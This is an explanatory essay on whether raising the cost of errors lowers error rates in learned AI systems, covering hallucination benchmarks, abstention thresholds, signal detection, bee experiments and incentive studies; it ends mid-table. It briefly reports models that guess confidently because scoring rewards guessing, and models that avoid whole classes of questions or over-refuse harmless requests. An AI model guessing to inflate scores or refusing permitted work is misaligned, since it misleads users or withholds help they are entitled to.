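# Whether raising the cost of errors reduces error rates in learned AI systems

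## What counts as an error, a cost and a lower error rate

A learned AI system gets its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Learned systems can make many mistakes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to OpenAI's language model o4-mini, which answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left only 2.6% unanswered. The people who build and run learned systems often try to reduce mistakes by making each one more costly.

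Suppose a company runs a reference service on a model like this. A customer may act on a false date but can look elsewhere after reading "I don't know", so the company decides to attach a high penalty to wrong answers. It then has to decide where the penalty will apply.

### Where the cost can enter

One way to put a cost on errors is a trained penalty, which subtracts points from the model's training score for each wrong answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to improve this score, so the penalty changes the model itself. The penalty's size, L, is the number of points a wrong answer loses when a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. An abstention is any response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know".

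The company can also state a penalty in the instructions that go with each question, for example, that a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" scores zero. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect ends if the operator deletes the text. Such instructions can still change error rates substantially. On the same 4,326 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong answers and left 63.2% unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues added a line to each question explaining that errors carried no penalty and that the model should always make its best guess, the same model gave 21.8% correct and 76.7% wrong answers.

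If the company does neither, the cost falls on people after deployment, such as the customer who acted on the false date, the firm that pays compensation, or sometimes a bystander. These losses vary widely. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison, an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented load limit for a lift. Such losses don't change the model's weights or appear in its prompt. They affect the model only if somebody responds by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or taking it out of use.

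Penalties on public tests are a borderline case. If the model is not shown the scoring rule, the penalty cannot change its answers during the test. The penalty may well change the next model, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with test scores in mind.

### How the weights get their values

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "dog". For each photograph, the classifier outputs a probability for each label. A formula called the loss turns the gap between those probabilities and the true label into a single number. The most common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The training program works out which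 small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the changes and goes on to the next photographs. Every photograph counts equally unless the developer multiplies the loss on some of them, which is the usual way to raise the cost of a classifier's errors.

Such adjustments cannot prevent some errors. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of labeling the same pet photographs with each pet's birthday. The photographs don't indicate the date, so a classifier would keep making errors however advanced its algorithm was. A heavier penalty for errors would not add the missing information, and could only give the system an incentive to decline to answer, if it has that option.

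*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two stages of a language model's training separately. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The loss is again logarithmic, and it depends only on the probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The text has no labels for true and false, so standard pretraining cannot penalise a statement for being false.

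Models pretrained on error-free text still make errors. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate in a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also point out that a model that only outputs "I don't know" would make no errors, but would fail at predicting text.

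The second stage, post-training, refines the pretrained model, often to make it more truthful or less dangerous. It commonly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces sample outputs, a scorer grades them, and the weights are updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training that penalizes a language model's wrong answers usually does so through this grade. Without such a penalty, the grade can favour guessing. For example, if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and can't lose one. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

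### What to count

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the set of questions behind the o4-mini figures. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and an error is an answer that conflicts with the reference answer. The grades give three measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The wrong-answer rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those not attempted. Accuracy when answering is correct answers as a share of questions answered. o4-mini had a coverage of 97.4%, a wrong-answer rate of 76.8% and an accuracy when answering of 21%. For GPT-5-mini, before it was told to guess, the figures were 36.8%, 20.8% and 43%. GPT-5-mini looks far more reliable, but it answered only 16% of all questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini.

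An invented set of 100 questions keeps the arithmetic simple, because the number of wrong answers is also the wrong-answer rate in per cent.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Declines the 35 questions on which it is least sure | 50 | 15 | 35 | 77% |
| Declines 35 questions at random | 39 | 26 | 35 | 60% |
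| Has learned more, answers everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | none |

The second system makes 25 fewer errors than the first but also gives ten fewer correct answers. Whether that is a good trade for its users depends on how much an error harms them. The fourth system has the same wrong-answer rate as the second but gives 35 more correct answers, a difference the wrong-answer rate alone doesn't show. Even declining at random cuts the errors from 40 to 26, without identifying which answers were likely to be wrong. A fall in the wrong-answer rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless coverage and the number of correct answers are also reported.

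Published figures need to be compared with care because papers use similar names for different fractions. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, calculates one hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not refuse to answer. It counts a claim that the grader cannot verify as wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. By this second definition, the fourth system in the table has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains when it would be wrong, and the second system has a rate of 30%.

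Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives its wrong-answer rate across all questions. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, so its wrong-answer rate is about 49%. Claude 4.5 Haiku has a much lower hallucination rate, 26%, and a wrong-answer rate of about 22%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

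Single scores that combine the measures have a related weakness, because they all assign a value to an abstention, usually implicitly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that plain accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, a hallucination rate counts it as a correct one, and the difference between the two counts it as halfway between right and wrong. Jackson and colleagues' headline index is correct answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions, which amounts to a penalty of L = 1. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero, placing it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

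Which model ranks first also depends on the measure. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard showed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon with the best net score (54).

Harmful outputs need their own count, because an output can be harmful without being mistaken, as with accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) describes one common measure, the share of unsafe requests that a model fails to decline. A model that declines more often lowers this share but also refuses more harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. A sensible report gives both rates, much as *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates abstentions on queries that call for one from abstentions on queries the model could have answered. Stanford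 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes a trade-off of this kind in recent research, in which gains in safety came with losses in accuracy.

### Four ways to make fewer errors

A higher cost of errors could lead a system to make fewer of them by using a stricter cutoff, putting more effort into each decision, learning better or avoiding the task.

A stricter cutoff makes the system require stronger evidence before it answers, but doesn't change what it has learned. This cutoff is called the criterion, the point on the scale of evidence at which a decision-maker switches from one response to the other. Under the scoring above, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds L/(1+L), so a penalty of 3 puts the cutoff at 75%. When the system can't abstain, moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example,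 if the penalty for missing a tumour rises, a detector that can only output "yes" or "no" should flag more scans, and it will then miss fewer tumours but wrongly flag more healthy people.

GPT-5-mini's low wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA seems to come from a strict cutoff for when to answer, because the low rate disappeared when the instructions called for guesses. The cutoff was quite well placed, since the model had mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly. When it guessed, correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and wrong answers by about 56.

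A cutoff can also discard many correct answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained on competition mathematics with a penalty of 10 declined about a third of the problems, and a version trained without a penalty got 75.2% of those problems right. Declining them was still the better policy under the experiment's scoring at that penalty, though a student who wanted the solutions might have preferred the attempts.

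More effort means more computation on each decision, such as longer reasoning, a second attempt or a check against a source. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of this by having a model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of all questions, and its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. Much of that gain again came from abstaining. When the model had to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, its correct answers rose from 71% to 73%, and three other leading models gained one or two points. The extra work by itself produced only these small gains, and it took roughly double the computation or more. Because the experimenters imposed the extra work, the result doesn't show whether a higher penalty for errors would lead a model to do it unprompted.

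Better learning would be the most valuable of the four. Here a trained penalty changes the weights so that the system tells the cases apart more accurately whatever the payoffs, an ability that psychologists and statisticians call discrimination. The result would be fewer errors at the same coverage and with the same effort. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in November 2025 to 68% a year later, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed the questions that had become too easy. But a leaderboard cannot separate the effect of penalties from that of larger models or more data, so the gain is not evidence that penalties improved learning.

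Under avoidance, unlike under a strict cutoff, the system ignores the evidence in the particular case and declines a whole class of questions or requests, including those it would have handled well. A model that always declines is the extreme case, and error rates alone may not reveal milder ones. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights judging by its name, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. None of the three models with the lowest rates was among the three most accurate. A model could reach 1% by judging very well when to answer, or by hardly ever answering.

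More than one of the four routes can operate in a single experiment. Telling them apart requires measuring coverage, correct answers and computation as well as errors, and ideally a rerun in which the system has to answer everything. The evidence has to show which routes occur when errors are penalized more heavily, and how many correct answers are lost, how much extra work is done and how many harmless requests are refused as a result.

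## What decision theory predicts when errors cost more

Decision theory identifies the choice with the best average result when the outcome is uncertain. For the company's reference service, it predicts how a system that maximises its average score would respond as the penalty L rises. The prediction depends on p, the probability that the system's best answer to a question is correct, and assumes that the system knows p.

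### The threshold for answering

With one point for a correct answer, L points lost for a wrong one and zero for an abstention, answering a question brings an average score of

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the system should answer only if p is greater than t = L/(1 + L). The threshold t is 0 when L = 0, 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, 90% when L = 9 and 99% when L = 99. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). OpenAI proposed in 2025 that test questions should state the penalty in this form, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (One of the paper's examples pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

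With no penalty, the best policy is to answer everything. Most of the popular benchmarks that OpenAI surveyed score answers this way.

The company could get the same threshold by rewarding abstentions instead of penalising errors. Adding L to each of the three scores and then dividing by 1 + L leaves a correct answer at 1, raises a wrong answer to 0, and raises an abstention to L/(1 + L), which is t. This shifts and rescales every policy's average score in the same way, so the best policy stays the best. For example, when L = 3, taking away three points for a wrong answer gives the same incentive as awarding three quarters of a point for "I don't know".

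*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every cost, leaves the best decisions unchanged. Higher stakes therefore don't have to make a system more cautious. If the company gave ten points for a correct answer and took away thirty for a wrong one, the threshold would still be 75%.

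The idea of assigning a cost to abstentions goes back at least to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the model in which errors and rejections each have a cost. In that model, the best classifier rejects an input whenever the expected cost of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it.

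Banks face the same choice when they lend. Elkan discusses a set of German loan records in which a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default loses it 5. Refusing a loan neither earns nor loses money, so a refusal is an abstention with L = 5, and the bank should lend only if the chance of repayment is above five sixths. Elkan warns that people often get such costs wrong by measuring them from different baselines. The published costs for these records counted refusing a good customer as a loss of 1 and a repaid loan as zero, even though the bank loses no money by refusing and gains money when a loan is repaid.

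### A hundred questions at five penalties

Suppose the reference service receives 100 questions. It can answer 50 of them with 95% confidence, 30 with 70% and 20 with 30%, and these confidence levels are accurate. The table shows the expected results if it follows the rule. The last column shows its score if it answers every question instead.

| L | Threshold | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Score | Score if it answers everything |
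|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 74.5 | 25.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 57 | 49 |
| 3 | 75% | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 40 | −2 |
| 9 | 90% | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 25 | −155 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2,450 |

A penalty of 3 cuts wrong answers from 25.5 to 2.5, but it also removes 27 correct answers. The whole improvement comes from abstaining.

The errors also fall in steps. Raising L from 3 to 9 changes nothing, because the service has no questions with a confidence between 75% and 90%. An experiment that tests only two penalties can therefore give very different results depending on which two it compares. Comparing 3 with 9 would show no effect, while comparing 0 with 3 would show a tenfold reduction in errors.

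Avoiding each additional error means giving up more correct answers than the last. Dropping the 20 least certain questions gives up 6 correct answers to avoid 14 wrong ones, or about 0.4 per error. The ratio is 2.3 for the 30 questions in the middle and 19 for the 50 easiest. The system should drop each group when the penalty for an error reaches that group's ratio. Chow showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects inputs at each cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the newly rejected inputs are those right at the cutoff, so their chance of error is known.

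No single policy in the table is best at every penalty. OpenAI therefore argues for stating the threshold in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to each penalty. If the threshold is unstated, a model that abstains often will score higher than other models at some penalties and lower at others, unless it is always right.

These predictions assume that the system accurately estimates its chance of being right. Suppose it believes it has a 95% chance on the 30 questions where its real chance is 70%. At L = 3 it will answer them, giving 11.5 wrong answers instead of 2.5 and scoring 34 instead of 40. Raising the penalty to 9 doesn't stop it from answering them, because 95% is still above the threshold, and its score falls to −35. It skips them only when the penalty exceeds 19, and then it skips the 50 easy questions too.

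A model's misjudgement of its chance of being correct is a practical concern. In a comparison that OpenAI reprints, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often they were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses the term behavioural calibration for answering exactly when the chance of being correct exceeds the stated threshold. Comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds tests for this without asking the model for a probability.

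### When the system has to answer

If the service can't abstain, it gives 25.5 wrong answers at every penalty. The reason is simple algebra. With N questions and C correct answers, the number of wrong answers is N − C, so the score is

C − L(N − C) = (1 + L)C − LN.

Since N and L are fixed, the score always rises with the number of correct answers, so the policy that gets the most right is the best one at any L. A larger penalty only rescales the score. This result leaves open whether a different scale would change how quickly a particular training method reaches that policy.

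The result changes when a system can make two kinds of error and only one of them becomes more costly. Signal detection theory describes this case. Suppose a tumour detector scores each scan for the strength of the evidence that a tumour is present. Scores for healthy people follow a bell curve centred on 0, scores for patients with tumours follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two centres in standard deviations, called d′ (d-prime), measures how well the detector discriminates between the two groups. Here d′ is 2.

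The detector flags every scan above its criterion. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common and both errors cost the same, the best criterion is 1, halfway between the centres. The detector then misses 16% of tumours and wrongly flags 16% of healthy people.

If a missed tumour is penalised nine times as heavily as a false alarm, flagging a scan is worthwhile once the probability of a tumour exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. With this pair of curves, the odds of a tumour at evidence level x are e^(2x − 2). A 10% probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, which gives a criterion of 1 − (ln 9)/2, or about −0.1. The second row of the table shows the effect. In the third row, a wrong verdict of either kind loses nine points, a correct one earns one point, and the detector may refer a scan to a radiologist for zero points.

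| Costs | Tumours missed | Healthy people flagged | Scans referred | Wrong verdicts, all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equal, no referral | 16% | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| Misses nine times as costly, no referral | 2% | 54% | 0% | 28% |
| Both errors cost 9, referral allowed | 2% | 2% | 52% | 2% |

When misses cost more, the detector makes more errors in total. In 1,000 scans, half of them with tumours, it misses 9 tumours instead of 79 but flags 270 healthy people instead of 79. This is still the right choice for a hospital with these costs. If a false alarm costs one unit, the total cost of errors falls from 793 units to 350. The detector discriminates no better or worse than before, because d′ is 2 throughout. Someone who looked only at the average error rate would wrongly conclude that the penalty had made it worse, while someone who looked only at missed tumours would wrongly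 conclude that it had become far more accurate.

Referral lowers both error rates, but it sends more than half of the scans to the radiologist. Lowering both rates without referral would require better discrimination. At d′ = 3 and equal costs, for example, the detector would make each error about 7% of the time.

Elkan's example of credit card fraud shows how far such a criterion can move. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a genuine one. Approving a payment earns 2% of the amount if it is genuine and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. Most of the large payments it refuses at that lower cutoff may well be genuine.

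### When a higher cost can improve accuracy

So far the system's evidence about each question has been fixed. A higher penalty can lead to more correct answers if the system can do extra work on a question and that work improves the evidence.

Suppose that the service can look a question up, at a cost in computation worth c points, and that this raises its chance of a correct answer from p to q. If it would have answered anyway, the lookup changes its average score by

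(1 + L)(q − p) − c.

The benefit grows with L, so a penalty can justify work that wasn't worthwhile without one. If the lookup doesn't change the probability, the benefit is zero at every L and the system only loses c.

Suppose that, on the 30 questions with 70% confidence, a lookup deducts half a point and raises confidence to 96%. Without a penalty for errors, the higher confidence adds only 0.26 points per question, so the system should guess. Once the penalty L exceeds about 0.9, it should look up the answers. Wrong answers then fall from 9 to 1.2 and correct answers rise from 21 to 28.8, while the system still answers all 30 questions. But if L exceeds 11.5, the remaining 4% risk of error outweighs the expected gain, so the system should abstain without looking anything up, which leaves no correct answers on these questions.

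Extra work can also help by showing which answers are likely to be wrong, even if it doesn't improve the average answer. A check might divide the 30 answers into 20 with a 95% chance of being right and 10 with a 20% chance, which leaves the average at 70%. At L = 3, the system would decline all 30 questions without the check, but with it can answer 20 and expect to get 19 right and one wrong. Kalai and colleagues used this kind of check when they had Gemini 3 Pro answer twice and compare its answers. Without a penalty for errors, the check wouldn't affect the decision to abstain, because the system would answer every question anyway.

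Whether more computation improves the evidence depends on the question. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model that answered without reasoning first, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. The question contained all the information needed, but these models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters, and spelling the word out let R1 count the letters. The test didn't raise the penalty for errors, and the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison only shows that extra computation can help on this task.

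On other tasks, a system can't do better because of its design. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. OpenAI gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", where the choices are "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't use the pronoun. If both sentences are equally common and the model has to choose, it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever the penalty for an error. To do better, it would need to use more of the preceding text.

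Searching helps with missing facts, and OpenAI cites several studies in which it reduced false statements. But when a search finds nothing, a scoring rule with no penalty for errors still favours guessing. Breaking strong encryption takes more computation than any system can realistically use. OpenAI also points out that some real-world questions can't be answered, whatever the model's size or ability to search and reason.

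### Facts that the system never learned

Facts missing from the training text are a more common problem, and the lower bound on a pretrained model's errors applies to them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived an early version of this bound for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that don't follow from other facts. The monofact rate is their term for the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text.

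The bound rests on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of them about people who appear only once. The estimated chance that the next statement is about someone new is then 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If many people have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

A pretrained model imitates the text it learned from, including how often that text gives the birthdays of little-known people. It will therefore give birthdays for people it has no information about, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong because only one of 365 is right for each person.

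OpenAI's 2025 paper extends the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of the pretrained model satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples it drops to about 8% minus δ, so the simple rule that the error rate is at least about s applies only to large training sets. The paper also describes a learning method that makes errors at almost exactly the rate s, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

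The last term, δ, measures a special kind of calibration, defined over the responses to which the model gives more than a certain small probability. It is the difference between how often the model produces one of these responses and how often they occur in the training text. OpenAI argues that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all those responses up or down by a common factor would lower the training loss, and training should find that improvement. A model that replied "I don't know" far more often than its training text did would have a large δ, and the bound would then allow it to make few errors.

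The theorem follows from a more general one about telling true statements from false ones. In the test it uses, half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and each is classified using the model's own probabilities. The share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus δ and a term that is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For arbitrary facts absent from its training data, the model can do no better than chance on the test, so almost everything it writes about them is wrong.

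The theorem on arbitrary facts makes several strong assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. OpenAI expects real text, which does contain them, to produce higher error rates.
- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it.
- Users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in training. OpenAI calls this kind of assumption unrealistic but again expects more errors where it fails.
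- The model is calibrated in the sense above, which is plausible for pretrained models but often not for models after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and Vempala had also assumed that each document contains a single fact. They acknowledged that models might make fewer errors when documents contain several, in which case their bound would not apply. Their theory doesn't explain invented references either, because texts usually mention a book or article more than once.

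*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once (the monofact rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the monofact rate because the models also became less well calibrated, which the theory allows for. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and false statements fell by up to 40%. They used no penalty for errors, so a fall in false statements after a change in training isn't by itself evidence that a penalty caused it.

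The assumption that facts follow no pattern is the easiest to dispute. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that Kalai and Vempala treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, whereas in science some are much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct new proposals. In their theory, if each plausible conjecture has a 50% chance of being true, a model makes about one discovery for every false conjecture. With a penalty of 3, the model should abstain from all such conjectures. That would suit the reference service, but probably not a laboratory that can test conjectures cheaply.

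None of these results makes errors inevitable in a finished system. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never states a falsehood. A penalty applied after pretraining can make a language model behave more like this program, and the penalty can be small for facts the model doesn't know at all. Abstaining beats guessing a birthday at random once the penalty L exceeds 1/364, or about 0.003 points, and it is still the best response when the penalty is 3 or 99.

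## Experiments on people and animals: do higher stakes improve accuracy?

According to decision theory, when a decision-maker has to give an answer, higher stakes improve overall accuracy only if they lead to extra work and that work improves the evidence. Biologists, psychologists and economists have tested both steps.

Some experiments penalize a wrong choice, for example with a mouthful of bitter liquid, while others offer a bigger reward for a right one. A reward alone leaves the penalty L at zero, so people have no reason to abstain. If a bigger reward makes them more accurate, it is probably because they worked harder.

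### Bees and bitter flowers

Bees learn which flower colours go with sugar, and experimenters can penalise mistakes by pairing the wrong colour with quinine, which tastes very bitter. Robert, Callendret and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Bottom-up Cuing Effects on Target Detection and Discrimination in Bumblebees*, used quinine because earlier studies had found that it made bees more accurate, though only when the colours were hard to tell apart.

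In *Aversive Reinforcement Improves Visual Discrimination Learning in Free-Flying Honeybees*, Avarguès-Weber, de Brito Sanchez and colleagues (2010) trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze with a different colour in each arm. One colour came with sugar solution, and the other with plain water for half the bees and concentrated quinine for the rest. After 15 training trials, each bee chose between the colours again with no sugar or quinine in the maze.

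When the two colours were similar, the bees trained with quinine chose correctly 70.8% of the time, while those trained with water chose correctly 45.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the colours were very different, the scores were 82.3% with quinine and 75.9% with water, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Each group had only eight or nine bees, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit for colours that were easy to tell apart.

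A shift in criterion can't explain the result on similar colours. The bees had to pick one of two arms, and a bee that was merely more cautious would still have picked the right one only half the time. The bees chose at random when both arms had the same colour, so they couldn't detect the quinine from a distance.

It is harder to say whether the quinine taught the bees to see a difference between the colours or gave them a reason to use a difference they could already see. Chittka, Skorupski and Raine (2009), in *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making*, warn that animals try to get rewards and avoid punishment rather than excel at an experimenter's task. If errors do them little harm, a quick guess may be their best policy. The bees trained with water lost little by entering the wrong arm, so their poor score doesn't prove that the colours looked the same to them.

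Another result suggests that the quinine penalty taught bees to avoid one colour as well as seek another, although this did not make them clearly better at the original choice. After training bees on very different colours, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues let them choose between the unrewarded colour and a new one. The quinine group picked the unrewarded colour 34.8% of the time, while the water group picked it 56.4% of the time and showed no clear preference.

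### Slower choices and better ones

Information from the senses is noisy, and a longer look or sniff averages out some of the noise. Fast decisions therefore tend to be less accurate than slow ones, a pattern called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Chittka and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to keep sampling a smell until a buzzer sounded. They were more accurate when the buzzer came later. Mice that could set their own pace sniffed only briefly and made more mistakes, perhaps because a guess still had a 50% chance of a reward.

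If animals hold back effort in this way, a penalty for errors could make them try harder. Chittka, Dyer and colleagues reported this effect in *Bees trade off foraging speed for accuracy* (2003). Rodríguez-Gironés, Trillo and Corcobado describe the experiment's design in *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning* (2013). Bumblebees learned to tell apart two similar colours while the wrong flowers held water for two days, quinine for one day and water again for a final day. Accuracy rose when the quinine was introduced and fell when it was removed.

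Wang, Chittka and Ings (2018) report in *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics* that all the bees in the 2003 experiment became slower and more accurate when the penalty for errors rose, though individuals still differed consistently in how much they favoured speed. Dyer gives the same account in Fresh Science's *What can bees teach us about speed shopping?*. All the bees went through the conditions in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the rise in accuracy. Practice can't explain why accuracy later fell, which suggests that the bees had been taking more care while the penalty was high and stopped when it was lowered.

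Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues got a different result. They let 40 bumblebees forage, one at a time, among eight flowers of one brown shade and eight of another. Half of the flowers in the target shade held sugar solution and the rest were empty. Flowers in the wrong shade held water or quinine. Each bee made 30 trips over about three hours, and the researchers switched half of the bees from water to quinine, or the reverse, midway.

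Bees that took longer to choose were more accurate, but quinine didn't make them take longer. Over the whole first half, the quinine bees were more accurate, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.098). The difference was clearer in the last trips of that half (p = 0.016). In the second half, bees that had started with quinine remained more accurate even if their wrong flowers now held water, while bees that encountered quinine only in the second half showed no measurable improvement.

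Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues suggest that an early taste of quinine aroused the bees and kept them attentive for hours. The bees rarely drank from a wrong flower after the first few trips, so the lasting effect can't have come from repeated punishment. The statistical support is fragile, however, because the differences between groups were significant only with a correction for each bee's decision time. The researchers suspect that the same is true of the 2003 experiment.

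Quinine also made some bees fly back to the nest after their first taste and refuse to forage for long periods. During that time they made no errors but collected no sugar.

More accurate foragers don't always collect more food. Wang and colleagues had bumblebees choose between two shades of yellow flower, then fitted a quarter of the better flowers with model crab spiders whose foam-covered arms held a visiting bee for two seconds. The bees that decided faster collected nectar at a higher rate when there were no spiders, but the more accurate bees did so when spiders were present.

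When both shades offered some sugar, most bees also became less accurate at choosing the better shade once the spiders appeared. Looking for spiders may have taken attention away from colour. The bees may also have chosen poorer flowers to avoid the spiders, which were only on the better ones. Wang and colleagues counted any visit to a poorer flower as an error, so their score can't separate the two explanations.

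The trade-off between speed and accuracy has exceptions, because more time helps only while it brings in more evidence. Chittka and colleagues note that when people judge at a glance whether a scene contains an animal, slower decisions aren't reliably more accurate, and with some briefly shown patterns they may even be less accurate. An article in Scientific American describes honeybees that also seemed to be an exception.

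### A month's income for a correct answer

Economists who don't run experiments often argue that people would overcome well-known errors of reasoning if enough money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this in 2019 with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for a flat payment, then two questions about a different bias for a possible bonus. One of the second pair was picked at random, and a correct answer to it earned either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130), with no penalty for a wrong answer. The larger bonus exceeded the students' median monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

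The questions covered four biases:

- Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive scan then has a chance of cancer of only about 7.8%, because false alarms among the many healthy women far outnumber true detections. Most people guess much higher.
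- Anchoring means letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. A digit from the student's phone number led to an anchor of either about 20 or about 80. The student then had to say whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimate the exact time.
- The Wason selection task tests a rule such as "all cards with an even number on one side are green on the other". The student sees 3, 8, green and brown, and should turn over only the 8 and the brown card. Many people turn over the green card, which can't break the rule.
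- The Cognitive Reflection Test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10.

For the base-rate and card problems, each student received one abstract version and one that was easier to picture. In the easier-to-picture versions, the base-rate problem used frequencies and a diagram, and the card problem asked which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

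The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question, or about 72 extra seconds. The table compares the two bonuses. Its last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the improvement, in percentage points.

| Task | Extra time | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
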